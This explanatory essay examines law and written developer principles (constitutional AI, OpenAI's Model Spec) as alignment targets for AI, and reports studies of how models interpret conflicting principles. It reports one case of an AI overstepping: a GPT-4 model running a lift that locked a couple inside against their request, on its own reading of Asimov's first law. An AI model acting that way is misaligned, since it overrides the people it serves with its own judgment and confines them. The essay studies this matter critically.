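An agent that obeyed every law would have helped enforce slavery where it was legal. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-aligned system clearly must refuse to follow laws that support slavery or genocide. They find other cases harder, such as a tax law that harms a minority too weak to change it. If AI systems pick which laws to follow, the law no longer applies equally to everyone. Kolt and colleagues suggest international human rights law as a possible limit on unjust national laws, though somebody would still have to interpret those rights.

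Boeglin answers that people should fix bad laws for everyone instead of giving AI a different set of rules. This is reasonable in a working democracy, but it offers little to people who have no say in their laws. O'Keefe and colleagues value human officials partly because they may refuse to help an aspiring dictator. A law-following agent would also refuse his illegal orders, but it might obey if he changed the law first.

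Strict obedience can cause harm under ordinary laws too. Legislators write many laws expecting people to break them occasionally and the police to overlook it. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that will not exceed the speed limit in a medical emergency. Boeglin would let agents accept some legal risk and concentrate on obeying laws that carry serious penalties and that officials regularly enforce. Agents would be more practical, but their obedience would depend partly on the chance of punishment, which is how Holmes's bad man decides whether to obey.

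More often, the law leaves the choice open. It may allow a woman to keep bees without settling whether she should warn her neighbours before the hive arrives. Boeglin suggests three ways for an agent to handle such gaps:

- look for moral principles behind the existing law
- switch to a separate ethical theory
- defer to the person it works for, by asking her or predicting what she would think

He considers the third option widely available because most AI systems will act for somebody. Where the law has gaps, an AI would then fall back on a personal target, with its weaknesses, much as decisions fall to the surrogate when an advance directive doesn't cover a situation.

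Some gaps in the law exist because legislators were thinking of humans. One person who books a restaurant table and cancels does little harm, but a million agents that each held five tables every evening would ruin the restaurant business. Other laws depend on a state of mind. Fraud, for example, usually requires intent, and people disagree about whether an AI system can have any. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a court could instead ask whether a reasonable person with the same information would have expected the harm.

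Conflicts between laws are the easiest of these problems, because legal systems have ways to settle them. In the United States, federal law overrides state law, and lower courts have to follow higher ones. Under one traditional principle of interpretation, if a legislature adopts two truly contradictory provisions at the same time, neither takes effect.

### Principles written by developers

AI companies already train models on written principles of their own. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, describe the original version of the best-known method, Anthropic's constitutional AI:

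1. A model answers a potentially harmful request.
2. A copy of the model criticises the answer using a principle chosen at random from a list, called the constitution.
3. The first model revises its answer. After several rounds, developers train a new model on the revisions.
4. The new model writes pairs of answers, and a model judges which of each pair better fits another randomly chosen principle. Developers use these judgments for further training.

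One early principle was that the model should prefer what "a wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would say. In Kaplow's terms, this is a standard, and a model works out what it requires in each case, thousands of times during training. If it conflicts with another principle, the one that affects a particular answer is picked at random.

Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares such a model to a judge. Both must apply general language to cases that its authors did not foresee, and both rely on past patterns, which a judge finds in precedent and a model in its training data. But a judge usually has to give public reasons, and a higher court can reverse her. He et al. point out that AI training has no comparable check on how a model interprets a principle.

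They illustrate the danger with a conversation in which GPT-4 controlled a lift and had to obey Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to harm people or to let them come to harm through inaction. When a couple asked to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus, the model locked them in the lift. It later let them out, reasoning that keeping them there risked more harm than good. Both decisions are defensible readings of the first law.

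Anthropic and OpenAI have handled conflicts between principles differently. According to Kolt and colleagues, Anthropic's original 2023 constitution contained conflicting values and gave little guidance on choosing between them, a weakness Anthropic tried to correct in the 2026 version. Unlike the new version, the original also borrowed from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, ranks its rules in a "chain of command" and requires models to comply with applicable laws.

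A ranking of instructions works like a fixed rule when two of them clearly conflict, because the model follows the higher one. It helps less when the model has to judge what an instruction means or whether there is a conflict. Kolt and colleagues note that OpenAI explains a principle such as "uphold fairness" with a few short scenarios, far fewer examples than a court would have for a similarly broad legal standard.

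### How far the text decides the answer

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested how much written principles leave open. They started with a list of 3,307 values and had AI models write questions in which two of the values conflicted. In one, a user has to address the board in 30 minutes and wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs. An AI can't both follow the user's instructions and give sound business advice.

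Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the questions. For each question, another model wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it), and scored each real answer on it. Disagreement was the standard deviation of these scores. Most of the models disagreed substantially on over 70,000 of the more than 300,000 questions.

The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, using 1,000 questions from each of three groups. Three AI judges read the spec and each answer, and the majority decided whether the answer complied.

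| OpenAI models' answers | Random questions | Questions that divided all 12 models | Questions that divided the OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five complied | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one did not | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| None complied | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

Five very different answers are more likely to include a bad one, which partly explains the second row. The last row is more informative because five very different answers should usually include one that complies. When none does, the spec may contain a contradiction that no answer could satisfy. Zhang and colleagues found such contradictions when they read examples. But the five models come from one company and may share the same flaws, so not every failure comes from the spec.

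The judges also disagreed about the spec itself. Any two gave the same verdict about 70% of the time. Kappa across all three was 0.42, which implies that chance alone would produce agreement on roughly half of the answers. By majority vote, none of the OpenAI models complied on 9.7% of the questions that divided them most. When one judge's objection was enough to fail an answer, that figure rose to 49.4%. The estimate of how often the models violate the spec depends heavily on who interprets it.

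Zhang and colleagues designed the questions to create conflicts, so these rates are much higher than a normal user would see. They also counted "ambiguous" verdicts as failures. Both the models and the spec have since changed. Newer models may interpret rules more consistently, though that would not remove a contradiction from the spec.

Even answers that complied with the spec could be very different, because it allowed several approaches. The differences tended to depend on which company had built the model. Claude models gave more weight to ethical responsibility, Gemini to emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok to efficiency. On such questions, knowing which company built a model might help a user predict its answer more than reading the spec would.

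Better drafting can reduce the disagreement. He et al. had a panel of models judge whether responses followed various principles, using 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The panel's judgments became significantly more consistent when the researchers rewrote ambiguous principles, as a government agency might clarify a vague statute, and when they told the models which method of interpretation to use. However, rewriting a principle until a panel of models agrees on it could give it a meaning that its drafters never intended.

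### What the studies of courts support

Research on judges gives only limited support to the idea that written law makes decisions predictable. While sentencing guidelines were binding, they modestly reduced the differences between judges. In experiments where judges worked without appeals or colleagues, the applicable law had surprisingly little effect on their decisions. These results suggest that developers who want an AI system to follow a text will need to keep checking and correcting its decisions.

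AI systems may follow clear law better than judges do, as GPT-5 did in the car accident case. But the questions on which Zhang's models disagreed are more like the appeals that divided real judges, and earlier models often contradicted themselves on those appeals. AI that aims at law therefore looks most predictable when the rule is precise and the facts are plain, but those are also the cases where an agent is least likely to need help.

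Forecasts of court decisions are even weaker evidence of whether written law makes decisions predictable, because the best forecasters relied on how particular justices had voted. People could predict an AI system's behaviour from its past behaviour in the same way, whether it aimed to follow the law or one user's wishes.

### Reasons that do not depend on prediction

Law might still be a good target even if nobody could predict its application any better than relatives predict a patient's wishes, partly because its text is public. A user can read a statute before she acts and a critic can quote it afterwards, whereas a daughter's knowledge of her father is mostly in her memory. A company can publish its principles too, but Kolt and colleagues note that many leading reward models, which score a model's answers during training, are not public. When a reward model is private, people can read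 the company's principles but can't see how training applied them.

Courts can also settle disputes about whether an agent broke the law. A judge's answer is binding, even if neither side could have predicted it. Ethics has no such procedure, and a user who thinks a chatbot has misread its constitution cannot appeal to a court. But binding answers could be dangerous when every agent obeys them at once. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single district judge could change how all law-following agents interpret a law. Human officials would probably apply a bad ruling more slowly and less uniformly, leaving more time for an appeal.

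One reason for aiming AI at democratically made law is to avoid letting developers choose its values. O'Keefe and colleagues recall that in 2024 an attempt to make the images from Google's Gemini more diverse led it to produce pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943. Critics saw a company imposing its employees' politics on everyone else. Laws reflect political views too, but in a democracy voters can replace the people who make them.

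Developers can consult the public, as Anthropic did with about 1,000 US adults. The participants proposed more than 1,100 statements for a constitution and cast over 38,000 votes on them. One proposal was that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations, while another was that it should not be trained on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. A legislature would have to negotiate a text that could pass, and courts would later interpret it. As He and colleagues point out, many of the public's proposals were also too vague to work as statutes.

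The democratic argument doesn't apply to laws made by dictatorships, and it is weaker for people affected by a foreign country's laws, since they can't vote there. It could also weaken in democracies if AI systems come to draft and interpret much of the law. Kolt and colleagues warn that AI systems would then help write the rules meant to control them, and suggest leaving the most consequential legal decisions to humans.
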